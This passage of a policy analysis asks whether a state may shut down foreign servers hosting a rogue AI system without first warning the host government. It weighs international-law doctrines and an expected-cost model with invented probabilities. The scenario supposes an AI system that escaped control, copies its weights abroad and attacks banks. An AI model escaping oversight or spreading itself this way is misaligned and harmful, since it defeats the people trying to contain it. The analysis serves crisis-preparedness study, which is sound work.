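In the Commission's example, the state that receives the warning is also the wrongdoer that would move the money. Here, C would warn B's government, but the operator or the AI system would copy the weights. The example therefore fits best when B runs the system or is allied with the operator. If B is honest, C has to show that the warning would leak, which the injured state in the example does not have to show.

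The money is also in the injured state's own banks, so the state can freeze it without acting abroad, whereas C would have to act on B's territory.

Finally, a freeze is temporary. The Commission mentions temporary freezes and stay orders as measures that could qualify, and says countermeasures in general should be reversible as far as possible. Cutting the suspect machines' connections would be the nearest equivalent to a freeze. Erasing their disks would be much harder to defend as an urgent step to preserve C's rights.

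The exception covers only the notice and the offer to negotiate, not the earlier demand that B stop the breach. Dias (2024), in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*, argues that this demand is required even in urgent cases. She considers it a small burden because it needs no special form and the injured state can act immediately after making it. C could demand that B stop the attacks on C's banks without mentioning a shutdown. This would reveal less than a full warning, though an operator that heard about it might still start copying.

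Some states have frozen assets without first making a demand, but as Dias reports, an adviser to the Commission found in 1992 that the two sides in those cases were already in an open dispute and had exchanged accusations. B, by contrast, has not yet heard that C has a complaint.

The articles are not a treaty, so they bind states only where they reflect customary law, meaning what states generally do because they believe the law requires it. Dias doubts that the rule on notice and negotiation fully reflects customary law, since several states have consistently rejected a strict duty. She would let a state skip both steps, even without urgency, if taking them would defeat the purpose of the countermeasure and the two sides could still settle the dispute peacefully afterwards.

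### What individual states have said

Britain made the best-known objection to a strict duty of notice in 2018, when it said it did not agree that a state is always legally obliged to warn before responding to a covert cyber intrusion. CCDCOE's *Talk:Countermeasures* reproduces the passage, and CCDCOE's *Countermeasures* collects later statements by other governments. The table summarizes both.

| State and year | Position on notice | What it could mean for C |
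|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2018 | A state need not always warn first, if secrecy is necessary and proportionate | C could stay silent to protect its way into the machines |
| Brazil, 2021 | It is unclear whether the Commission's rules on countermeasures are customary law, and states should discuss whether countermeasures are lawful in cyberspace | C might have no right to take a countermeasure at all |
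| Canada, 2022 | States still need to define the scope of notification through practice | C would get no clear answer |
| Costa Rica, 2023 | A state must make a demand, give notice and offer to negotiate, unless this would defeat the purpose | C could skip all three steps if a leak would ruin the shutdown |
| Denmark, 2023 | There is a general duty to notify, but a state may not always be able to meet it in cyberspace | C would have to explain why it could not give notice |
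| Austria, 2024 | A state must make a demand, then give notice if the other state does not comply; the duty to notify may not apply in urgent cases | C would still have to make the demand |
| Czech Republic, 2024 | A state must make a demand, give notice and offer to negotiate; it may act without prior notice if this is urgent and preserves its rights | C would still have to make the demand and show that B was responsible |

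Austria and the Czech Republic put the most weight on notice and relax it only in urgent cases. Britain mainly wanted to avoid revealing "highly sensitive capabilities", much as the Pentagon wanted to protect its methods in 2016. On the British view, C might stay silent even with a week to spare, whereas Austria and the Czech Republic would require it to show that it could not wait.

Israel has argued that notice suits fields such as trade, where giving the other state a chance to reconsider does not ruin the planned response. This distinction is sensible because an operator warned of a shutdown may be able to lock C out within minutes, while a state cannot easily escape a planned tariff.

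Some governments also relax the demand. Dias counts at least five that might not require one in exceptional, urgent cases: the United States, Britain, Switzerland, Italy and Costa Rica.

Austria also considers that the law of state responsibility cannot justify exploiting weaknesses in another state's networks and planting hidden code there before that state has done anything wrong. If C had prepared its way into the management software months before the AI system escaped, that preparation could therefore be a legal problem in itself.

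All these positions concern notice to a state that has broken the law. They offer C little guidance on a host whose only role is that a rogue customer rented servers there.

### Necessity

Necessity fits a blameless host better because it does not depend on the host's conduct. Under Article 25, C would have to show that the shutdown was the only way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. The shutdown must also not seriously impair an essential interest of B or of the international community as a whole. A state cannot invoke necessity if it helped cause the emergency, which could be a problem for country A if it acted against a system that one of its own companies had built.

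The article does not mention notice. But the requirement that the act be the "only way" may amount to a duty to ask first. The International Law Commission explains that a state cannot plead necessity if it had another lawful option, even a more expensive or less convenient one. Such options include cooperation with other states. If B's police could have cut the power within six hours of a phone call, C would struggle to show that it had to act alone.

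However, a warning is not much of an alternative if it would not work. If B could check the claim and act within the six hours, and before a leak let anyone copy the weights (*h* less than *d* + *m*), a warning could probably have worked and C's plea looks weak. If B needed longer, C has a respectable argument for acting first.

C would need evidence about this particular host, such as an official who owns part of the data center or an earlier warning that leaked. A general fear of leaks shouldn't be enough. Every government can leak, so if that fear were enough, a state would never have to consider cooperation.

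C would not be the only judge of whether it met these conditions. In a 1997 case about a dam project on the Danube, the International Court of Justice accepted necessity as an excuse in principle but rejected Hungary's use of it. The court was not convinced that abandoning the work was Hungary's only option. The Commission adds that some uncertainty about the future is acceptable if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly established the danger. C can prove the break-ins at its banks, but its claim that the system will spread in six hours is a forecast, so C should keep a record of the evidence behind it.

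C also has to consider blocking the data center's traffic on its own networks, which it can do without B's permission. That might protect the banks for a while, and if the thefts were the only danger, C might not need to interfere with the machines in B. But blocking traffic would not stop the system from copying itself to a third country.

Two older cases help show how strict the test is. Britain's bombing of the *Torrey Canyon* wreck in 1967 drew no international protest, but Britain had tried other remedies first and the ship lay outside any country's territory. The *Caroline* incident of 1837 is closer to C's situation. British forces entered the United States and destroyed an American-owned ship that was carrying recruits and supplies to rebels in Canada. The Commission thinks this was a case of necessity, though lawyers often cite it as self-defense.

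Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied that Britain had to show a need "leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Six hours leaves some time to deliberate, so C could pass Webster's test only if contacting B would use up that time or tip off the operator. The two governments closed the matter in 1842 by agreeing that an overpowering necessity could sometimes justify such an act, though the British envoy added that it should be as brief as possible.

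Arbitrators have required an attempt at contact in at least one emergency. In 1985 French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in New Zealand. France later agreed to keep two of the agents on a Pacific island, then removed both early, citing medical and family reasons. The arbitrators asked, among other things, whether France had tried in good faith to get New Zealand's consent. The case is only a loose guide to necessity, because it concerned distress, a separate excuse for acts that save lives, and because the agreement already required consent. Still, it suggests that a tribunal would ask C whether it had tried to reach B.

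The Commission also notes that a captain who enters a foreign port to save lives must still report the arrival and give the authorities any information they require. By analogy, an emergency might excuse C for entering B's machines without permission, but it would be a poor excuse for not telling B afterwards.

A warning could even strengthen a plea of necessity. If the hospital's records are on the same machines, shutting them down before the hospital can switch to backups might seriously harm one of B's essential interests, which would defeat the plea.

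### Self-defense

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself against an armed attack. Most NATO members that have taken a position set a high threshold, distinguishing an armed attack from lesser uses of force, although the United States does not, according to ComplexDiscovery. For most of these members, thefts from C's banks would probably not count as an armed attack. Crashing C's power grid and killing hospital patients might, though states also disagree about whether a non-state attacker can trigger the right to self-defense.

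Article 51 requires a state to report its defensive measures to the UN Security Council immediately. This gives B no advance warning, since C can report after it has acted.

B's innocence is also a problem for a claim of self-defense. The Commission's article on self-defense mainly excuses what a state does to its attacker, and it leaves open how the excuse applies to other states. Some governments, including the United States, argue that they may act against an attacker in another country if that country is unwilling or unable to stop the threat. Others reject this.

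The legal scholar Ashley Deeks tried to give the test clearer limits in *"Unwilling or Unable"* (2012). She argues that the acting state should normally ask the host to deal with the threat and give it reasonable time to respond. The acting state could skip the request if it had strong reasons to believe the host was working with the attacker or would tip it off. The American decision not to tell Pakistan about the bin Laden raid fits that exception.

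In the six-hour case, C cannot claim that B is unwilling to act before asking it to. C might be able to show that B was unable to act in time, for example because nobody in B's government could identify the machines. But this would be hard to argue if B could have acted after a warning from C.

### The duty to warn civilians in war

If C and B were at war, the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions could also apply. It requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect the civilian population, "unless circumstances do not permit". The warning is for the people in danger, so a secret call to B's foreign minister would not by itself satisfy the rule.

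The rule matters most if C plans to bomb the data center. According to the NATO positions that ComplexDiscovery describes, a remote shutdown counts as an attack under the rule only if C should expect it to injure people or cause damage. Stopping a few servers might not qualify, but cutting off a hospital's life-support equipment would. Militaries commonly read the exception to cover operations that depend on surprise. C could try to rely on this reading if a public warning would let the operator save the weights, but it would still have to take other precautions to protect the technicians inside.

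None of this applies in the six-hour case, because C and B are at peace. C cannot avoid asking for consent by treating the shutdown as an act of war, since it would first need a lawful reason to use force.

### What C could defend after six hours

C's best legal position probably combines necessity with consent. C could cut the suspect machines' connections at once while calling B, and ask permission for everything else. Under the Commission's commentary, necessity excuses only what is strictly necessary, and a temporary cut is easier to defend than a shutdown. C could argue that nothing milder would keep the weights in place while B checked the claim. That argument would be stronger if C had first made sure the hospital could manage without the connection.

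The next step would then depend on B's answer. If B agreed, its consent could cover shutting down the machines and searching the disks. If B asked for more time, the system would have fewer ways to use the delay, so C would find it harder to claim that it had to go further alone. If B refused, C would have to restore the connections or show that it still had no other way to protect itself from the danger.

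## Weighing the risks with a worked example

If the law lets country C choose whether to warn country B, C must weigh the risk that B misreads an unannounced shutdown against the risk that a warning leaks. The calculation below uses invented numbers to illustrate how C can work out which of its guesses matter most.

People who study conflict over AI sometimes put numbers on guesses like these. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 percent chance that China would sabotage American AI development in response, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 percent chance that such threats or attacks slow AI development by at least six months. These estimates are one person's opinions, but a reader who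 disagrees with one can replace it and see how much the result changes.

### Two costs and six probabilities

Let *E* be the harm if B misreads the shutdown as an attack, and *L* the harm if the AI system survives. (*L* no longer means the lead time, and *m0* and *m1* below are probabilities, not copying times.) C can measure both harms in any unit, because only their ratio affects the choice.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
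|---|---|---|
| *m0* | Chance that B misreads the shutdown if C gives no notice | 0.3 |
| *m1* | Chance that B misreads it after a warning | 0.1 |
| *f0* | Chance that the shutdown fails if C gives no notice | 0.2 |
| *c* | Chance that B cooperates after a warning | 0.5 |
| *fc* | Chance that the shutdown fails if B cooperates | 0.05 |
| *q* | Chance that someone uses a leak in time, if B does not cooperate | 0.6 |

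A warning does not rule out misreading, because B may know exactly who acted and still see an attack. *How to De-Escalate a Cyber Conflict* (2022) points out that cyber conflict has no clear ladder of escalation, so two governments may disagree about which steps are serious.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) finds that defenders can typically stop a cyberattack if the warning is thorough enough, so the value of *q* is high. But it notes that Russia cut off Ukrainian power twice, and that defenders still cannot be sure of preventing a similar attack. An operator that expects an attack but doesn't know the date may therefore be much less able to resist it than one that does.

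If C gives no notice, its expected cost is *m0* × *E* + *f0* × *L*. If it warns B, the expected cost is *m1* × *E* + *f1* × *L*, where *f1* is the chance that the shutdown fails after a warning:

*f1* = *c* × *fc* + (1 − *c*) × [*f0* + (1 − *f0*) × *q*]

The first part of the formula covers a host that helps. The part in square brackets covers one that does not, where the shutdown either would have failed anyway or would have worked if nobody had used a leak. C should warn B if

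(*m0* − *m1*) × *E* > (*f1* − *f0*) × *L*

The left side is what C saves through fewer misreadings, and the right side is what it loses through more failures.

### What the numbers give

With the values in the table, *f1* is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.68, or 0.365. A warning cuts the chance of a misreading from 30 to 10 percent but raises the chance of failure from 20 to 36.5 percent. Warning is the better choice only if *E* is more than about 0.83 times *L*.

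The answer depends heavily on *c*. A helpful B lowers the chance of failure by 15 percentage points, from 20 to 5, while an unhelpful B raises it by 48 points, to 68. A warning therefore makes failure less likely only when *c* is above about 0.76, meaning that B is a little more than three times as likely to help as not. Above that threshold, a warning reduces both dangers, so there is no trade-off. The threshold is demanding, given that only 10 of the 34 countries that asked for records of their PlugX infections carried out the remote clean-up.

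If *L* is ten times *E* and *c* stays at 0.5, a warning prevents an expected loss of 0.2 × *E* and adds one of 1.65 × *E*, so C should stay silent. But even with losses this unequal, a *c* of about 0.73 would be enough to justify a warning. A government that most fears the system's survival should therefore spend its time finding out whether B would help, because a better estimate of *E* would hardly change the decision.

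If C would fail more than about 41 percent of the time when acting alone, a warning makes failure less likely even when B is no more likely to help than not. C might fail that often if it can reach only some of the machines.

The model also applies to the choice between warning many officials and warning a few. In the earlier example, thirty officials had a 45 percent chance of leaking and three had about 6 percent. Suppose that someone uses every leak in time. Telling thirty then gives a failure rate of 30.5 percent if *c*, the chance of useful help, is 0.5, while telling three gives about 19 percent even if *c* falls to 0.3. But three people may be less able to stop a misreading, so *m1* could rise.

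### Calling as the machines go off

Now suppose C calls B as the shutdown begins. The call cuts the chance of a misreading from 0.3 to 0.2 and leaves no time for anyone to react before the machines stop. Compared with silence, it lowers the expected loss by 0.1 × *E*.

The call could still help the AI system if it led someone to restore service too soon, for example because B sides with the operator and orders a restart. Calling is better than staying silent unless it raises the chance of premature restoration by more than 0.1 × *E*/*L*. That limit is 10 percentage points if *E* and *L* are equal, but only one point if *L* is ten times *E*. With an honest host, the call might instead lower this chance by stopping technicians from restarting the machines by mistake.

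The table compares the three options on the assumption that the call has no effect on when service returns.

| Case | No notice | Call as the action begins | Advance warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E* = 100, *L* = 100, *c* = 0.5 | 50 | **40** | 46.5 |
| *E* = 200, *L* = 100, *c* = 0.5 | 80 | 60 | **56.5** |
| *E* = 100, *L* = 1,000, *c* = 0.5 | 230 | **220** | 375 |
| *E* = 100, *L* = 1,000, *c* = 0.8 | 230 | 220 | **186** |

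An advance warning is harder to justify once the call is an option. A warning is better than silence if *E* is more than about 0.83 times *L*, but it is better than the call only if *E* is more than 1.65 times *L*, because the call already prevents some misreadings without risking a leak.

### What the formula leaves out

The AI system may keep doing harm while B considers a warning. In the first row of the table, an advance warning beats silence by 3.5 units. If the system does one unit of harm an hour, four hours' notice would cancel that advantage. C's own deliberations can also take time, as Cyber Command found in 2016.

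With several hosts, both sides of the comparison change. Suppose copies are running in three countries, each behaves independently, and one surviving copy is enough for failure. The chance of failure is then 49 percent without notice and 74 percent with it. But C could also quarrel with three governments instead of one. If each misreading does harm *E*, warnings are justified once *E* exceeds about 0.43 of *L*, roughly half the level for a single host. With fifteen hosts, failure is almost certain either way, so warnings add little risk.

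The 2016 operation offers a rough check on these numbers, because its roughly 15 warnings led to no known leak. If *c* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.6, each warning has a 30 percent chance of leading to a leak that someone uses, and the chance of no such leak in 15 warnings is only about 0.5 percent. Thirty percent is therefore probably too high for friendly governments that share an enemy, though it could be too low for a host that profits from the data center.

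C may also need B again. If acting without notice today lowered *c* from 0.8 to 0.5 in the next emergency, and both costs were again 100, C's best option would then cost 40 instead of 27.6. Smeets points out that states may change their methods merely because they expect someone to disrupt a network they are watching. An ally's spies could become more cautious after one unannounced shutdown, even if it did not harm them.

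Finally, the formula assumes that C is right about the AI system. Suppose that C is wrong one time in ten, that a warning would let B catch half of these mistakes, and that shutting down the wrong machines does 100 units of harm. Warning then prevents five units of expected harm, which is more than the difference between warning and silence in the first row.

A wrong diagnosis could also lead C to choose the wrong kind of response. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which players took the roles of senior American officials. They first faced a cyberattack of unknown origin that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the story, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible. Players who suspected China wanted to prepare for further Chinese aggression, whereas responding to a rogue AI system would require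 rapid cooperation with China. They thought it would be very hard to do both.

In the model, a mistake like that would change *c* itself, because C might treat a possible partner as the culprit. Players in all four exercises wanted a private channel to China set up beforehand. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised. They seem to have had American systems in mind, but the same reasoning supports cutting the suspect machines' connections before doing anything permanent.

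### When expected cost misleads

Multiplying the probability of an outcome by its harm works badly when the harm is enormous and the probability is mostly guesswork. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, note that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability of a catastrophe is the calculated figure times the chance that the argument is sound, plus the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed times the chance that it is flawed.

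Suppose C's analysts put the chance of a nuclear war after the shutdown at one in a million, but there is a 1 percent chance that their analysis is flawed, in which case the chance of war would be one in a thousand. The full probability is then about 11 in a million, and most of it comes from the possibility that the analysts are wrong. Allowing for this kind of error hardly changes a figure like *m0*, which is already 0.3, but it matters a great deal for the small chance that a misreading ends in war.

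Even if C gave up on such numbers, it would still have to act or wait. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that risk managers cannot avoid imprecise and contested probabilities when doing nothing is itself one of the options. It also considers the objection, known as Pascal's mugging, that a large enough claimed disaster could rule out almost anything, however unlikely the disaster. It replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. This is fair for AI in general, but it does not show that this particular system in B would cause a disaster. Unless *c* was above 0.76, C could always justify silence by claiming a large enough *L*. B could answer with an equally frightening *E*.

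Expert surveys can supply a risk estimate, but the estimate is still uncertain. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a similar break-even calculation to work out when a country should stop racing to build superintelligence. It takes a 15 percent risk from large surveys but notes that those studies are subject to significant model uncertainty.

Another approach is to choose an option that does reasonably well across many guesses. RAND, an American research organization, calls uncertainty "deep" when people do not know or agree on how actions, consequences and probabilities are related. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) recommends a method for such cases that does not rely on one best estimate of the future. In the example, suppose that both costs are 100 and C knows only that *c* and *q* each lie between 0.2 and 0.8. An advance warning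 could then cost anywhere from about 21 to 78 units, while a call as the action begins would cost 40 across the whole range. A cautious government would choose the call, provided it was confident that B would not restart the machines.

Different rules for handling uncertainty can still favor different preparations. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) rated how useful government abilities would be across a range of imagined AI crises. Joint international action ranked near the top under most rules. When they counted only abilities that could stop a crisis outright, the ability to contain a deployed AI system ranked first. They had rated only 13 of 65 abilities, each at most twice, and they treat the ranking as provisional. They also found loss-of-control scenarios in which as many as 12 of the 13 had no substitute. If that is typical,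 a state acting alone would often lack something essential, and an *f0* of 0.2 is too optimistic.

### Which numbers each position disputes

In the 2016 dispute over warning allies, the officials who feared damaged relations were making a claim about *E*, and those who feared leaks were making one about *q*. Each side could have accepted the other's estimate without changing its mind. The table shows what several positions imply, changing only the numbers on which each position differs from the original example.

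| Position | Disputed numbers | A warning beats silence if |
|---|---|---|
| Warn first, because B will help | *c* = 0.8 | Always |
| Act first, because B will leak | *c* = 0.2, *q* = 0.9 | *E* is more than 2.7 times *L* |
| Act first, because B will probably stay calm | *m0* = 0.15 | *E* is more than 3.3 times *L* |
| Cut the connections, then consult B about the rest | *q* = 0.15 | Always |
| Warn B, because copies are already abroad | *f0* = 0.9, *fc* = 0.85 | *E* is more than 0.025 times *L* |
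| Sabotage a rival government's own AI project | *c* = 0, *q* = 1 | *E* is more than 4 times *L* |

The last position reflects the deterrence by sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe. B would then be the target, so C could expect no help and should assume that B would use every warning. *L* would also have a different meaning, because C would fear B's control of the system more than a loss of control.

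Supporters of rules agreed in advance can accept all the starting values, because they want to change those values. A standing agreement could raise *c* and lower *m0*.

C can improve some of these estimates before an emergency. It can test its access to learn about *f0*, ask B for help with smaller incidents to learn about *c*, and use file sizes and connection speeds to estimate how quickly someone could exploit a leak. *E* and *L* are harder to settle because they depend partly on values. Delaney notes that people who think sabotage could well lead to a nuclear winter will put avoiding escalation first, while those who think nobody can make superintelligence safe without a long pause may accept even missile strikes to force one.

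Governments can still reduce *E* without agreeing on its size. For those who want rivals to be able to stop each other's AI projects, Delaney suggests building data centers in remote places, away from critical civilian and military infrastructure. If the machines in B had been in a separate building, C could have switched them off without affecting the hospital's records.
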